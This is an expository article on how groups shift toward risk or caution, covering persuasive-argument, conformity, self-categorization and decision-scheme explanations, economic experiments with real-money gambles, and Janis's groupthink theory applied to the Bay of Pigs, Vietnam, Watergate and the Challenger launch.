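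In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur argued that persuasive arguments alone could adequately explain polarization. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron disagreed. They thought social comparison motivated people to shift their positions and arguments made the shift easier. In 1986 Daniel Isenberg published a meta-analysis of 33 effects from 21 articles. The average correlation with polarization was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison. Isenberg concluded that both processes operate, usually together, and that arguments tend to have the larger effect.

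The second conclusion is less secure than the first. The size of such a correlation depends on how strongly the experimenters varied the arguments or the information about others' positions, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. An experimenter who supplied six excellent arguments and a vague hint about others' answers would find that arguments mattered more. *Meta-analysis*, a 2024 article on research methods, still uses the causes of group polarization as its example of an unsettled theoretical question.

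### Joining the majority

In Brown's account, people shift their positions to stay ahead of the others in their group. A simpler explanation is that they may want to agree with the others. Conformity can shift a group's average, as when a lone dissenter joins the majority. This explanation predicts that people in the minority will switch to the majority's position, whether it is riskier or more cautious, even without discussion.

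Most of Jagau and Offerman's participants took part in versions that tested this. Before choosing again, they learned which option the majority of their group had preferred when deciding alone. When there was no default and each person's choice affected only their own pay, people in the minority switched in 42.1 per cent of cases and people in the majority in 14.4 per cent. In other versions, which also had a default, people switched in 35.7 per cent of cases where only conformity predicted it and in 22.9 per cent where only Eliaz and colleagues' theory did.

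Some of this switching may be inconsistency. The options were close in value, and participants changed about a quarter of their choices even when they knew nothing about the majority. Someone who chooses carelessly is more likely to end up in the minority, and is likely to leave it when choosing again. Jagau and Offerman did not run a version in which people simply chose twice, which would have measured this effect. But the gap in switching rates between minority and majority members doubled, from 17 to 35 percentage points, when one person's choice could determine the whole group's pay. Carelessness should have been about the same in both cases, so it cannot account for the increase.

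Even compromise can produce a shift if people with extreme views compromise less than others. In *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization*, Turner and Smaldino propose this as a simpler explanation than the psychologists' theories. Suppose three members demand a 6, a 4 and a 2 in 10 chance of success, an average of 4. The boldest member doesn't move, and the other two move halfway toward the average. The demands become 5, 4 and 2. Their average falls to about 3.7, so the group has become bolder even though nobody wanted to outdo anyone.

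The social psychologist John Turner and colleagues developed *self-categorization theory* in the 1980s. According to the theory, members move toward the view they consider typical of their group, which is one that resembles other members' views and differs from those of outsiders. The most typical member is the one with the highest ratio of average distance from outsiders to average distance from other members.

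A group's five members might demand chances of success of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in 10 and compare themselves with a more cautious group whose members all demand 9. The member at 5, the group's average, is 4 points from the outsiders and on average 1.5 from fellow members, a ratio of 2.7. The member at 4 is 5 points from the outsiders and on average 1.75 from fellow members, a ratio of 2.9. This ratio is the highest in the group, so the norm is 4, and the group becomes bolder as members conform to it. If the outsiders all demand 1 instead, the norm is 6 and the group becomes more cautious. With outsiders on both sides, the norm stays at 5. Hogg, Turner and Davidson tested these three predictions with choice dilemmas in 1990 and reported support for them.

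Diane Mackie and Joel Cooper showed in 1984 that the effect of an argument depends on who makes it. They played students a recorded discussion about university entrance tests. Students who thought the speakers belonged to a group they were about to join moved toward the speakers' view, while those who thought the speakers were rivals moved little. Both sets of students heard the same words, so the arguments alone cannot explain the difference.

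In most choice-shift experiments, however, no rival group is present, so researchers applying the theory have to assume that members compare themselves with outsiders who hold the views missing from the group. Researchers rarely know which outsiders participants have in mind, and if they are free to choose any, they can explain a shift in either direction after the fact.

### Shifts without persuasion

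In 1973, the American psychologist James Davis began with how a group gets from several preferences to one decision, a step that the other explanations tend to neglect. A *social decision scheme* is a table that gives the probability of each group decision for every possible split of opinion among the members. Under a majority scheme, a group split three to two chooses what the three want. Researchers record what people prefer alone, calculate what groups of them would decide under various schemes, and see which scheme comes closest to what real groups decide.

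Suppose that five members demand minimum chances of success of 3, 3, 3, 5 and 9 out of 10 before accepting a risk. The mean is 4.6, but a majority already agrees on 3. If the group settles on 3, a researcher who compares this with the mean will report a risky shift of 1.6 points, although nobody was persuaded. If the members instead demand 7, 7, 7, 5 and 1, the mean is 5.4 and the majority settles on 7, so the same comparison shows a cautious shift of 1.6 points. These shifts are aggregation effects, and they disappear when the group's decision is compared with the median.

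On this account, the direction of a shift depends on whether dissenters favor more or less risk than the majority, and members' private views do not change. This happened when Zajonc and colleagues imposed majority rule in their light-prediction experiment. Eliaz and colleagues cite a 1982 survey by Davis and Verlin Hinsz, which found that the majority's preference largely predicts the direction of the shift in choices between two options.

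But a decision scheme applies only where a group makes a decision. The students in Myers, Wong and Murdoch's experiment never had to agree on anything, and their individual answers still moved. A scheme also doesn't explain why a minority gives way when there is no formal vote. The members who wanted 5 and 9 might have been persuaded by arguments, given in to social pressure or wanted to go home.

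### When the more extreme view is correct

A group's shift after discussion can be a correct response to its members' pooled evidence. Suppose that a new component is as likely to be sound as not, and that five engineers each test it privately with a method that gives the right answer seven times in ten. All five tests indicate that it is sound. Each engineer, knowing only their own result, puts the chance that the component is sound at 70 per cent. If they compare notes and the tests are independent, the correct figure is 0.7⁵ ÷ (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or 98.6 per cent. Engineers who require a 90 per cent chance would each have refused to use the component before the discussion but should accept it afterwards.

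Sobel (2014), in *On the relationship between individual and group decisions*, gives a general explanation of why a rational group may go further than any of its members. People who start from the same expectation and receive imperfect evidence should move only part of the way toward what their own evidence suggests. When a group pools several pieces of evidence that point the same way, it has reason to move further. Sobel proves that almost any combination of individual recommendations and group decision could be rational if nothing is known about who had what information. In *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation*, Nicolas Roux and Sobel set out conditions under which the best decisions for groups vary more widely than the best decisions for individuals, as they would if groups polarized.

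A group's decision is therefore not necessarily wrong just because it is more extreme than its members' individual choices. But if almost any decision could be rational, a shift is also little evidence that the group pooled its information well. Judging that requires knowing what each member knew beforehand. In the questionnaire studies, everyone read the same short story, so members had little to pool beyond their own reasoning and experience. Jagau and Offerman's participants shifted even though they had no private information about the gambles and did not discuss them.

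Real groups also pool information badly. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus gave members of small groups partly different facts about candidates for an office. The groups talked mainly about the facts everyone already had and often missed the best candidate. If the five engineers had all read the same test report, the right answer would still be 70 per cent however long they talked. But when five people each cite the same report, it can easily sound as if there were five tests, and the repetition that Brauer and colleagues studied might then push the group well past what its evidence supports.

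### Predicting the direction

A group's initial lean helps forecast which way it will go, but the average can mislead. If five members demand 4, 4, 4, 9 and 9, their average is 6. With the neutral point at 5, group polarization suggests that they will become more cautious, but a majority vote would settle on 4. A forecaster therefore needs to know each member's answer and whether the group will vote.

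The distribution of arguments among members matters most when the unshared arguments oppose the group's initial leaning, as in the group whose members shared two reasons for the risk but each knew a different objection. That group becomes cautious only if members raise their objections. Stasser and Titus's result suggests that they may not, in which case the discussion will cover only A and B, the reasons they already share.

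Who speaks first affects what the group discusses and which view appears to be the majority's. In an experiment published in 1988, Davis and colleagues polled evenly divided mock juries one member at a time and found that a run of identical early votes could sway the people who voted next. Similarly, an opening speaker who favors risk might make a divided committee seem to favor it before half the members have spoken. But the evidence on speaking order is much thinner than the evidence on initial lean, and it comes more from votes than from open discussion.

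Shared identity makes group members more willing to shift position together, but whether they become bolder depends on whom they contrast themselves with. Start-up staff who pride themselves on being less timid than a large competitor have a reason to become bolder, which they would lack if they compared themselves with gamblers.

Who bears the outcome also matters. In Jagau and Offerman's experiment, participants who had chosen the gamble against a cautious majority switched to the sure amount in 67 per cent of cases when they could determine the whole group's pay, compared with 34 per cent when only their own pay was at stake. Those who had played safe against a bold majority switched to the gamble in 37 per cent of cases when they could determine the group's pay, compared with 48 per cent when only their own was at stake. Each figure rests on only a couple of dozen people, so the asymmetry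 is tentative. If it holds, responsibility for other people makes members defer more readily to a cautious majority than to a bold one, which is nearly the opposite of what Wallach, Kogan and Bem expected.

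## Groups choosing between gambles for real money

Most of the psychologists' evidence came from asking people to advise imaginary characters, and the advisers lost nothing if their advice was bad. Since the late 1990s, economists have repeated the comparison between groups and individuals using gambles with stated odds and cash payouts. Some of their groups took more risk than individuals, some less, and some about the same.

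### How economists measure risk acceptance

The most common method is a list of paired choices. Zhang and Casari (2009), in *How groups reach agreement in risky choices*, offered students at Purdue University either 50 tokens for certain or a gamble that paid 150 tokens or nothing. The chance of winning was zero in the first row of the list and rose by five percentage points a row, to 70 per cent in the fifteenth. Most people switch from the sure amount to the gamble at some row, which shows the lowest chance of winning they will accept. Respondents to the Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire stated this figure directly. Zhang and Casari paid for one row, drawn at random at the end, so a careless answer in any row could cost participants money.

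A gamble with a one-in-three chance of 150 tokens is worth 50 on average. A *risk-neutral* person, who cares only about the average payoff, therefore switches to the gamble in the eighth row, where the chance reaches 35 per cent. People who switch later are *risk-averse*. Economists often express risk aversion as a single number, r, by assuming that y tokens are worth y^(1−r)/(1−r) to a person. If p is the chance of winning, the person then accepts the gamble when p × 150^(1−r) exceeds 50^(1−r), so p must exceed (1/3)^(1−r). That threshold is 33 per cent if r is zero and 58 per cent if r is 0.5.

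Another method is an investment task devised by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters. Participants receive 100 cents and can invest any part of it. They have a one-in-three chance of gaining two and a half times what they invested, and otherwise lose it. Each cent invested gains about a sixth of a cent on average, so a risk-neutral person invests everything. Researchers can also ask for bids for a lottery ticket and compare each bid with the ticket's average payout.

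Payment matters because people treat large imaginary sums differently from large real ones. *Comparing small-group and individual behavior in lottery-choice experiments* (Baker, Laury and Williams, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which people became more risk-averse when researchers raised the real prizes, but not when they raised hypothetical ones. Stating the odds also helps, because no member then has private evidence about the chance of winning, so a shift cannot come from pooling such evidence. Researchers can also tell whether a group moved toward the option that pays more on average, whereas nobody can say what chance of success Mr A should have demanded.

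### Groups that took more risk

Sutter (2008), in *Individual behavior and group membership*, gave the investment task to 64 individuals and 28 teams of three in Jena. Over nine rounds, the individuals invested an average of 39.4 of their 100 cents and the teams 55.7. Each team member received everything the team earned, so the stakes per person were the same. Individuals invested nothing in 17.5 per cent of their choices, and teams did so in 4.4 per cent of theirs.

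Nieboer (2013), in *Risk taking in diverse groups*, repeated the experiment in Nottingham with the same instructions and software. The 69 individuals invested 39.7 per cent of their money and the 85 groups invested 47.0 per cent. This gap was less than half as large as Sutter's but statistically significant. Men invested more than women and made up 55 per cent of the people who decided alone but 43 per cent of those in groups. The gap might have been wider if the share of men had been the same in both.

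Both experiments compared groups with people who were not in them. *From individual decisions to team decisions under risk* (2023) studied the same 532 Ethiopian farmers deciding first alone and then in pairs. They could put up to about two days' average income into a gamble that was equally likely to double or halve the stake. They invested 32 per cent of that amount when alone and 40 per cent in pairs. The pairs were anonymous, and experimenters carried spoken messages between the partners. The more cautious partner was more willing to give way. Since everyone decided alone first, some of the increase may have come from familiarity with the task.

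Zhang and Casari's 120 students also worked through the list alone before forming groups of three. The groups chatted online for two minutes and had three attempts to agree. If they still disagreed about the row drawn for payment, they earned nothing. In the rows where the gamble was worth more than 50 tokens on average, individuals chose it 57.4 per cent of the time and groups 61.7 per cent. In the rows where it was worth less, individuals chose it 2 per cent of the time and groups 0.4 per cent. The students had restated their own preferences just before the chat, and about a third of the 4.3-point increase had already appeared in those answers.

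### Groups that took less risk, or the same

Baker and colleagues used a list of ten choices between a safe lottery, whose two prizes were close together, and a risky one, whose prizes were far apart. Groups of three, who talked face to face and had to agree, made about as many safe choices as a separate set of individuals. But when the same people decided alone, then in a group, then alone again, the groups chose the safe lottery more often than their members had on average when first deciding alone. The group decision also affected what members chose afterwards.

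Shupp and Williams (2008), in *Risk preference differentials of small groups and individuals*, asked people to bid for tickets that paid $20 per person, with a chance of winning between 10 and 90 per cent. When the chance was 40 per cent or lower, the 16 groups bid a smaller share of the ticket's expected value than the 52 individuals did. When it was 80 per cent or higher, the groups bid close to the expected value and slightly more than the individuals. In a follow-up where people bid alone first, groups were again more cautious than their members' average at the four lowest chances of winning, and no different at the other five.

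Masclet, Colombier and colleagues (2009) found in *Group and individual risk preferences* that groups were more likely than individuals to choose safe lotteries. According to Temerario's *Individual and Group Behaviour Toward Risk* (2014), group members did not talk but voted up to five times to reach unanimity, and if they failed, a computer chose at random. Groups were more cautious than individuals mainly when the chance of winning was low, and members who liked risk changed their votes more readily than cautious ones. Participants could also bid for the right to decide alone, and those who liked risk bid more. If the same happens outside the laboratory, committees may lose some of their boldest potential members to self-selection before any meeting.

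In *Preferences over social risk* (Harrison, Lau and colleagues, 2013), anonymous groups of three decided by majority vote without talking. According to Temerario, the average r was 0.47 when people chose for themselves and 0.46 when they chose for the group. On Zhang and Casari's list, people with those values would demand a 55.9 and a 55.3 per cent chance of winning respectively, which is practically the same. People became somewhat more cautious when they knew the other members' preferences.

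| Experiment | How groups decided | If they could not agree | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutter | Discussion, consensus | No rule stated | Riskier |
| Nieboer | Discussion, consensus | No rule stated | Riskier |
| Zhang and Casari | Online chat, unanimity | No earnings | Riskier where the gamble paid more on average |
| Baker and colleagues | Discussion, unanimity | Majority vote | More cautious than their members' average |
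| Shupp and Williams | Discussion, unanimity | Average of members' bids | More cautious at poor odds |
| Masclet and colleagues | Repeated votes without discussion, unanimity | Random choice | More cautious, mainly at poor odds |
| Harrison and colleagues | One vote without discussion, majority | Did not arise | No difference |

Harrison and colleagues may have found no difference because their participants had no chance to persuade one another and no need to agree. But how groups reached agreement cannot explain why the other results differ, since face-to-face discussion ended in bolder choices in Jena and Nottingham but in more cautious ones in the work of Baker and colleagues and, when the odds were poor, in that of Shupp and Williams.

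The odds account for more of the conflict, though poor odds did not always make groups more cautious than individuals. They did in several experiments, but Sutter's teams invested more than individuals with only a one-in-three chance of winning, possibly because the gamble was profitable on average. In the experiment by Masclet and colleagues, the safe lottery paid €40 or €32 and the risky one €77 or €2. With a 30 per cent chance of the higher prize, the safe lottery was worth €34.40 on average and the risky one €24.50, so a group that avoided the risk was also choosing the option that paid more on average. Perhaps groups move toward whichever option does so. That would fit Zhang and Casari's results, but not those of Shupp and Williams, whose groups bid even further below a ticket's average worth than individuals did when the odds were poor.

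### Teams that avoided risks with no reward

The clearest evidence for this idea comes from *Teams Take the Better Risks* (Kuon, Mathauschek and Sadrieh, 1999), which appeared in a journal in 2007 under the names Rockenbach, Sadrieh and Mathauschek. At the University of Bonn, 16 individuals and 16 three-person teams each made 16 choices between two lotteries. The researchers measured a lottery's risk by its standard deviation, which is larger when the possible prizes lie further from their average.

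In eight of the pairs, which the researchers called investor pairs, the riskier lottery also paid more on average. One offered a choice between a 30 per cent chance of 650 points (195 on average) and an 80 per cent chance of 200 points, with 50 otherwise (170 on average). In the other eight, the gambler pairs, the riskier lottery paid less on average. One offered a choice between a 20 per cent chance of 600 points (120 on average) and a 90 per cent chance of 150 points, with 50 otherwise (140 on average). The standard deviation of the riskier lottery in that pair was eight times that of the safer one.

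Over all 16 choices, the teams' lotteries had a significantly higher total expected value and a significantly lower total standard deviation than the individuals'. Most of the difference came from the gambler pairs, where teams chose the better-paying lottery 73 per cent of the time and individuals 56 per cent. In the investor pairs, teams chose it 88 per cent of the time and individuals 81 per cent, so the teams were, if anything, slightly bolder. As with the questionnaire's items, the shift an experimenter reported would depend on the mix of pairs.

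Video recordings suggested that the teams usually went with the majority, but that sometimes one member stopped a gamble by pointing out that the other lottery paid more and was no riskier. Kuon and colleagues turned this into a rule they call *excess-risk vetoing*. The majority decides unless a member proposes an alternative with a higher average payoff and no more risk, which the team then takes. A team of three will choose the riskier lottery in a gambler pair only if all three members want it, while two votes decide an investor pair. The researchers think the objection is hard to answer, and do not suggest that teams consciously followed the rule.

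To test the model, the researchers worked out what every possible hypothetical team of three, drawn from the 16 people who had decided alone, would choose under different rules.

| Share of choices for the better-paying lottery | Investor pairs | Gambler pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Real individuals | 81 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Real teams | 88 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Imaginary teams, simple majority | 86 per cent | 57 per cent |
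| Imaginary teams, majority with veto | 86 per cent | 88 per cent |

Simple majority voting would have left the gambler pairs almost unchanged, so ordinary aggregation does not explain the teams' caution there. But the veto rule predicts too much caution. The real teams' 73 per cent lies about midway between the two predictions, as if the objection succeeded only some of the time. Pair by pair, the veto rule fits better. Its squared errors total 0.29, against 0.53 for simple majority. But the researchers got the idea from watching the same teams whose choices they used to test it. Somewhat better support is that the teams' choices tended to differ more from the individuals' when the needless risk was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.68 across the eight gambler pairs.

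Zhang and Casari's groups followed a similar pattern. When one member disagreed with the other two, the dissenter usually lost, but prevailed twice as often when proposing what a risk-neutral person would choose (18 of 68 cases, or 26 per cent) as when proposing the opposite (12 of 91 cases, or 13 per cent).

Discussion did not make the Bonn teams rational in general. They were as likely as individuals to show a version of the Allais paradox, and to choose one lottery over another but set a higher selling price on the one they had rejected. Discussion helped them most when a member could point to an option that was better on both counts.

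### An average that hides shifts in both directions

Lima de Miranda, Detlefsen and Schmidt (2025), in *Can gender diversity prevent risky choice shifts?*, recruited 492 people in a student canteen in Kiel and formed 164 groups of three strangers. Each person chose one of six lotteries alone, and each group had to agree on one. The first lottery paid each person €4 for certain. The others depended on a coin toss and grew steadily riskier, up to the sixth, which paid €9 or €1. The average payoff rose to €5 by the fifth lottery and stayed there for the sixth. About half the groups decided before their members chose alone, and the order made no significant difference.

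The average choice was 3.48 for individuals and 3.58 for groups, so there was no overall shift. About 57 per cent of groups chose what their median member had chosen, 24 per cent were bolder and 18 per cent were more cautious. The groups that moved did so by an average of about two steps. If groups always moved toward the highest average payoff, many more would have moved toward the fifth lottery.

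The group's gender mix mattered more. Men chose riskier lotteries than women when alone (3.97 against 3.02), so mostly male groups would be bolder even if nobody's choice shifted. But groups with two or three men also chose lotteries 0.29 of a step riskier than their members' average. Groups with two or three women moved 0.07 of a step toward caution, which was not statistically significant. The risky shift in mostly male groups was not significant either when measured against the median member, though the difference between mostly male and mostly female groups was. That difference also remained when Lima de Miranda and colleagues compared each group's choice with that of its boldest or most cautious member.

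The shift of 0.29 of a step was small, worth about 7 cents a head, because each step between the first and fifth lotteries added 25 cents a head to the average payoff. Nieboer also found that groups with more men invested more. Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2014), in *Risk Taking and Information Aggregation in Groups*, add that Nieboer's all-male groups took more risk than men did alone, while the all-female groups took no more than women did alone. The Ethiopian farmers, whose pairs took more risk than individuals, were 97 per cent men. Differences in the share of men may therefore explain some of the conflict between the experiments.

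### Uncertain odds and other people's losses

Real committees seldom know the odds, and their members often hold different evidence about them. Bougheas and colleagues reproduced this situation with two packs of three aces. The good pack had two black aces and one red, and the bad pack had two red and one black. The experimenters picked a pack at random. Each of 84 students privately drew a card from it and decided how much of £10 to invest, knowing that the investment would pay off only if the pack was good. They then chatted in groups of three and decided again.

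A student with a black ace should put the chance of a good pack at two in three. If the other two members report one black ace and one red, their reports cancel out and the chance stays the same. Yet about half the students who heard such conflicting reports changed their investment. They tended to give more weight to the report that contradicted their own card, so those with good news became more cautious and those with bad news bolder. This error moderated their first opinions, whereas group polarization would have made those opinions more extreme. The students reported their cards honestly, and in most groups all three members ended up choosing the same investment, although they did not have to agree.

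In all these experiments, the people who made the decision also bore the losses. Sutter came closest to separating the two, in a version of the investment task where one person decided for three rounds and two others received the same payoff. The people who decided alone invested about as much as the teams did. They shared the decision with nobody, so diffusion of responsibility cannot explain why they took so much risk. But they stood to lose as much as the people they decided for, and none of them could lose more than the money they had received for the experiment.

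The bad outcomes were also fairly likely. In every gamble that carried any risk, the chance of the lower prize was at least 10 per cent. A committee that approves a drug or a launch, by contrast, may be accepting a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing strangers. Shupp and Williams's groups bid slightly more than individuals when the odds of winning were good, but the worst they risked was paying for a losing ticket. Their bids are weak evidence of how a group would treat a remote chance of disaster for other people.

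## Groupthink as Janis defined it, and the historical cases

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, was interested in decisions that put other people's lives at risk. In April 1961 President Kennedy approved a CIA plan to land a brigade of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, Janis wondered how Kennedy and his advisers could have fallen for "such a stupid, patchwork plan". While teaching a seminar, he suggested that they might have behaved like the ordinary groups in his research, whose members tended to seek agreement when solidarity was strong.

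Janis published the idea of groupthink in 1971, expanded it into a book in 1972 and revised it in 1982. In *Groupthink*, he defined the term as a way of thinking that people fall into when a cohesive group wants agreement so much that its members stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He chose the word to sound like the newspeak of George Orwell's *1984* and intended the unpleasant association.

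### From cohesion to failure

The theory is a causal chain. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, a critical review, set it out in full.

| Stage | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | A group whose members are at least moderately attached to it |
| Structural faults | Insulation from outsiders; a leader who promotes a favoured option; no methodical procedure; members with similar backgrounds and beliefs |
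| Provocative situation | Stress from an outside threat, with little hope of a better solution than the leader's; low self-esteem after recent failures, or because the task seems too hard or every option seems immoral |
| Striving for agreement | Members put unanimity ahead of realistic appraisal |
| Eight symptoms | An illusion of invulnerability; belief in the group's own morality; shared rationalizations; stereotypes of opponents; self-censorship; an illusion of unanimity; pressure on dissenters; "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information |
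| Seven defects of procedure | Too few options considered; too few objectives considered; no second look at the preferred option's risks; no second look at rejected options; a poor search for information; biased use of it; no contingency plans |
| Result | A lower chance of success |

Cohesion is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. The structural faults and the provocative situation make it likely. In 1972 Janis gave only cohesion and the first three structural faults as causes, and he added the others in 1982.

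Janis thought group members strive for agreement because it protects their self-esteem and peace of mind when they share responsibility for a vital decision. Feeling invulnerable reduces their anxiety about taking risks, and believing in the group's morality spares them shame.

Groupthink could therefore make a committee accept more risk without making anyone keener on risk. Suppose its members demand a 75 per cent chance of success, and the true chance is 50 per cent. If they talk themselves into believing that it is 85 per cent, they will approve a plan that their own standard should have ruled out. Groupthink could also make a committee too cautious, if its members rallied round a timid leader and dismissed the case for a worthwhile risk.

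### Polarization, conformity and unwanted agreement

Group polarization does not require cohesion, since even the groups of strangers in the 1962 repetition of Stoner's experiment shifted toward risk. Groupthink can occur without anyone changing their opinion. If five advisers all favour a plan before they meet and never examine it, they may fail in the way Janis described without becoming any more extreme.

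People often conform because they fear punishment. Janis expected this fear to weaken as members felt more accepted, so members of a close group should speak more freely. But in groupthink, he argued, members suppress their doubts because they have adopted the group's norms as their own, and this tendency grows with cohesion. Psychologists call private acceptance of a group's view *internalization* and public agreement without it *compliance*.

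Groups can also agree on something that none of their members wants. In 1974 the management scholar Jerry Harvey described a family who drove through the Texas heat to Abilene for dinner, then discovered that nobody had wanted to go. A secret ballot would have kept them at home, but it would change little in groupthink as Janis described it, because most members have come to believe in the plan.

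These distinctions are harder to apply to real decisions. The psychologist Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989 and found compliance in two of them, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War.

### The Bay of Pigs as Janis told it

The plan rested on assumptions that proved false. Kennedy's advisers believed that the United States could hide its part in the invasion, and they kept believing it after the news began to leak. They also expected obsolete B-26 bombers to destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack, and a small brigade to hold a beachhead against Castro's army. Janis put much of the blame on faulty intelligence, but he was struck that none of the advisers had questioned the CIA's planners about these assumptions.

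Kennedy probably asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, yet he ran the meetings in a way that protected the plan from criticism. Whenever someone raised a doubt, he let the CIA's representatives answer at once and did not ask whether anyone else shared it. He invited Senator J. William Fulbright to explain his misgivings to the group, then moved to the next item without asking for reactions. At the most important meeting, he went round the table for votes but did not call on Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on his staff and the only person there he knew had serious misgivings.

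Schlesinger had sent Kennedy and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, a memorandum with strong objections. In the meetings he raised only what he later called "a few timid questions". Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took him aside at a birthday party and told him that the president had decided: "Don't push it any further." Rusk had heard objections from three officials outside the group, including his own intelligence chief, and did not pass them on. Janis counted Robert Kennedy and Rusk as mindguards.

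Schlesinger remembered "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus". Janis thought the consensus was an illusion, because even the president, Rusk and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had widely different assumptions about the plan.

### The other fiascos and the two successes

Janis's first set of failures included three more decisions. In 1941 Admiral Husband Kimmel and his staff concentrated on training at Pearl Harbor despite warnings of a possible Japanese attack. When his intelligence chief reported losing radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers, Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, just outside Honolulu. In 1950 President Truman and his advisers sent troops across the 38th parallel into North Korea. From 1964 to 1967 President Johnson's circle kept escalating the war in Vietnam, which was also a case of continued investment in a failing course. Johnson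 greeted one doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". In 1982 Janis added the Nixon White House's cover-up of the Watergate burglary, which he came to regard as his best example.

Janis contrasted these failures with two successes: the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe after the Second World War, and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. The missile crisis is the more useful comparison because Kennedy consulted mostly the same people as he had before the Bay of Pigs, so a lack of talent cannot explain the earlier failure. Janis attributed the later success to Kennedy's changes to the group's procedures, but the advisers also had 18 months' more experience and a recent humiliation to learn from.

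McCauley distinguished two decisions in the missile crisis. The group quickly decided on a tough military response, and only then considered carefully what form it should take. He classed the first decision as groupthink and the second, which led to the naval blockade, as a success.

### Recoding the cases

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, tested part of the theory in 1979 by coding the public statements of leaders in five of Janis's cases. Leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues more simplistically than leaders in the other cases and spoke more favourably of the United States and its allies. They did not speak more harshly of their Communist opponents, although stereotyping opponents is one of the eight symptoms. Public statements are only indirect evidence of private discussion, since leaders often simplify an issue to win support for a policy they have examined carefully.

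McCauley checked whether the supposed causes of groupthink were present in six groupthink decisions and two successes. Cohesion and outside threat were present in all eight, so they could not distinguish the failures from the successes. He found the other six causes in 21 of 36 possible instances (58 per cent) in the groupthink decisions and 5 of 12 (42 per cent) in the successes. Without Watergate, where all six were present, the figure for the groupthink decisions falls to 50 per cent. A difference this small, with only two successes for comparison, is weak support for the theory.

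Watergate also shows that whether a group seems cohesive can depend on who counts as a member. In 1974 Bertram Raven analysed the relationships among 12 people around Nixon and concluded that they lacked team spirit, although they were loyal to him and wanted to belong. Janis replied that only five of them had made the crucial decisions, and that those five were cohesive.

*Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues, 1992) is the most ambitious study of the cases. The researchers used a Q-sort, in which raters arrange a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a group. The raters characterised ten decisions as they appear in historical accounts, and the researchers compared each pattern with an ideal case of groupthink and an ideal case of careful, or "vigilant", decision-making.

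*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a sympathetic review of the research, reports that this procedure reproduced Janis's sorting of his seven original cases. The procedure also classed Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink, which shows that groupthink need not produce a policy that looks bold. But two military rescues that Janis had suspected of groupthink did not fit: President Ford's operation to free the crew of the ship Mayaguez in 1975, and President Carter's attempt to free the American hostages in Iran in 1980. The Iranian mission failed and eight American servicemen died, yet the group that planned it seemed more vigilant than not.

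Tetlock and colleagues also tested Janis's causal sequence statistically. Structural and procedural faults strongly predicted striving for agreement, which predicted the symptoms of groupthink, which predicted poor decision-making. Cohesion and a provocative situation were only weakly linked to striving for agreement. The study covered ten decisions, many of them made by close-knit groups under threat, so it had little chance of detecting an effect of either. The researchers also measured cohesion by whether a group had clear, shared goals, whereas Janis had warm fellowship in mind.

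In 2002, Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow published a larger study, of 33 international decisions, that also supports the importance of structural faults (cited in Rose, 2011, *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*). The evidence for this part of the theory is stronger than the evidence for cohesion, which Janis considered central. A committee may therefore learn more about its risk of groupthink from how its leader runs meetings than from how well its members get on.

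### Political calculation in the declassified records

In 1998 Roderick Kramer, who studies organisations at Stanford, re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis had not had. He concluded that Janis had overstated the role of group dynamics. In Kramer's view, Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and they particularly wanted to avoid political losses and damage to their reputations.

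Such a president might approve a bad plan without misjudging its chances. The earlier threshold for approval, L/(L + G), applies only when refusing brings no loss. If refusing brings the decision-maker a loss of C, approval is better when p exceeds (L − C)/(L + G). Suppose L is three times G. The threshold is 75 per cent if refusing brings no loss, but falls to 50 per cent if the president's loss from looking weak equals G. Advisers who debated the plan openly would give him a better estimate of p, but he might still approve it.

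Kramer's findings do not rule out groupthink altogether. Schlesinger still kept silent, whatever Kennedy's motives were, and advisers may keep quiet because they sense that the president has political reasons to go ahead. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, read Kramer as suggesting that a wish to keep political power can itself produce groupthink in government. On that reading, though, cohesion no longer drives groupthink.

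Glen Whyte proposed another rival explanation in 1989, drawing on group polarization. He argued that groups often frame a decision as a choice between losses, which makes individuals more willing to gamble, and that discussion and pressure for uniformity then increase that willingness. This could explain why a group took a reckless risk even if its members disliked one another.

### The Challenger launch

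On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the temperature at lift-off as 36°F (2°C).

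For a decade, groupthink was the leading social-scientific explanation for the Challenger accident, according to Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*. Researchers pointed out that NASA had never lost anyone in flight, which may have made its staff overconfident, and that the worried engineers worked for an outside firm. In 1989 James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer examined the presidential commission's report and found 88 statements relevant to the theory. About twice as many indicated the presence of some element of groupthink as its absence, and the ratio rose during the last 24 hours before launch.

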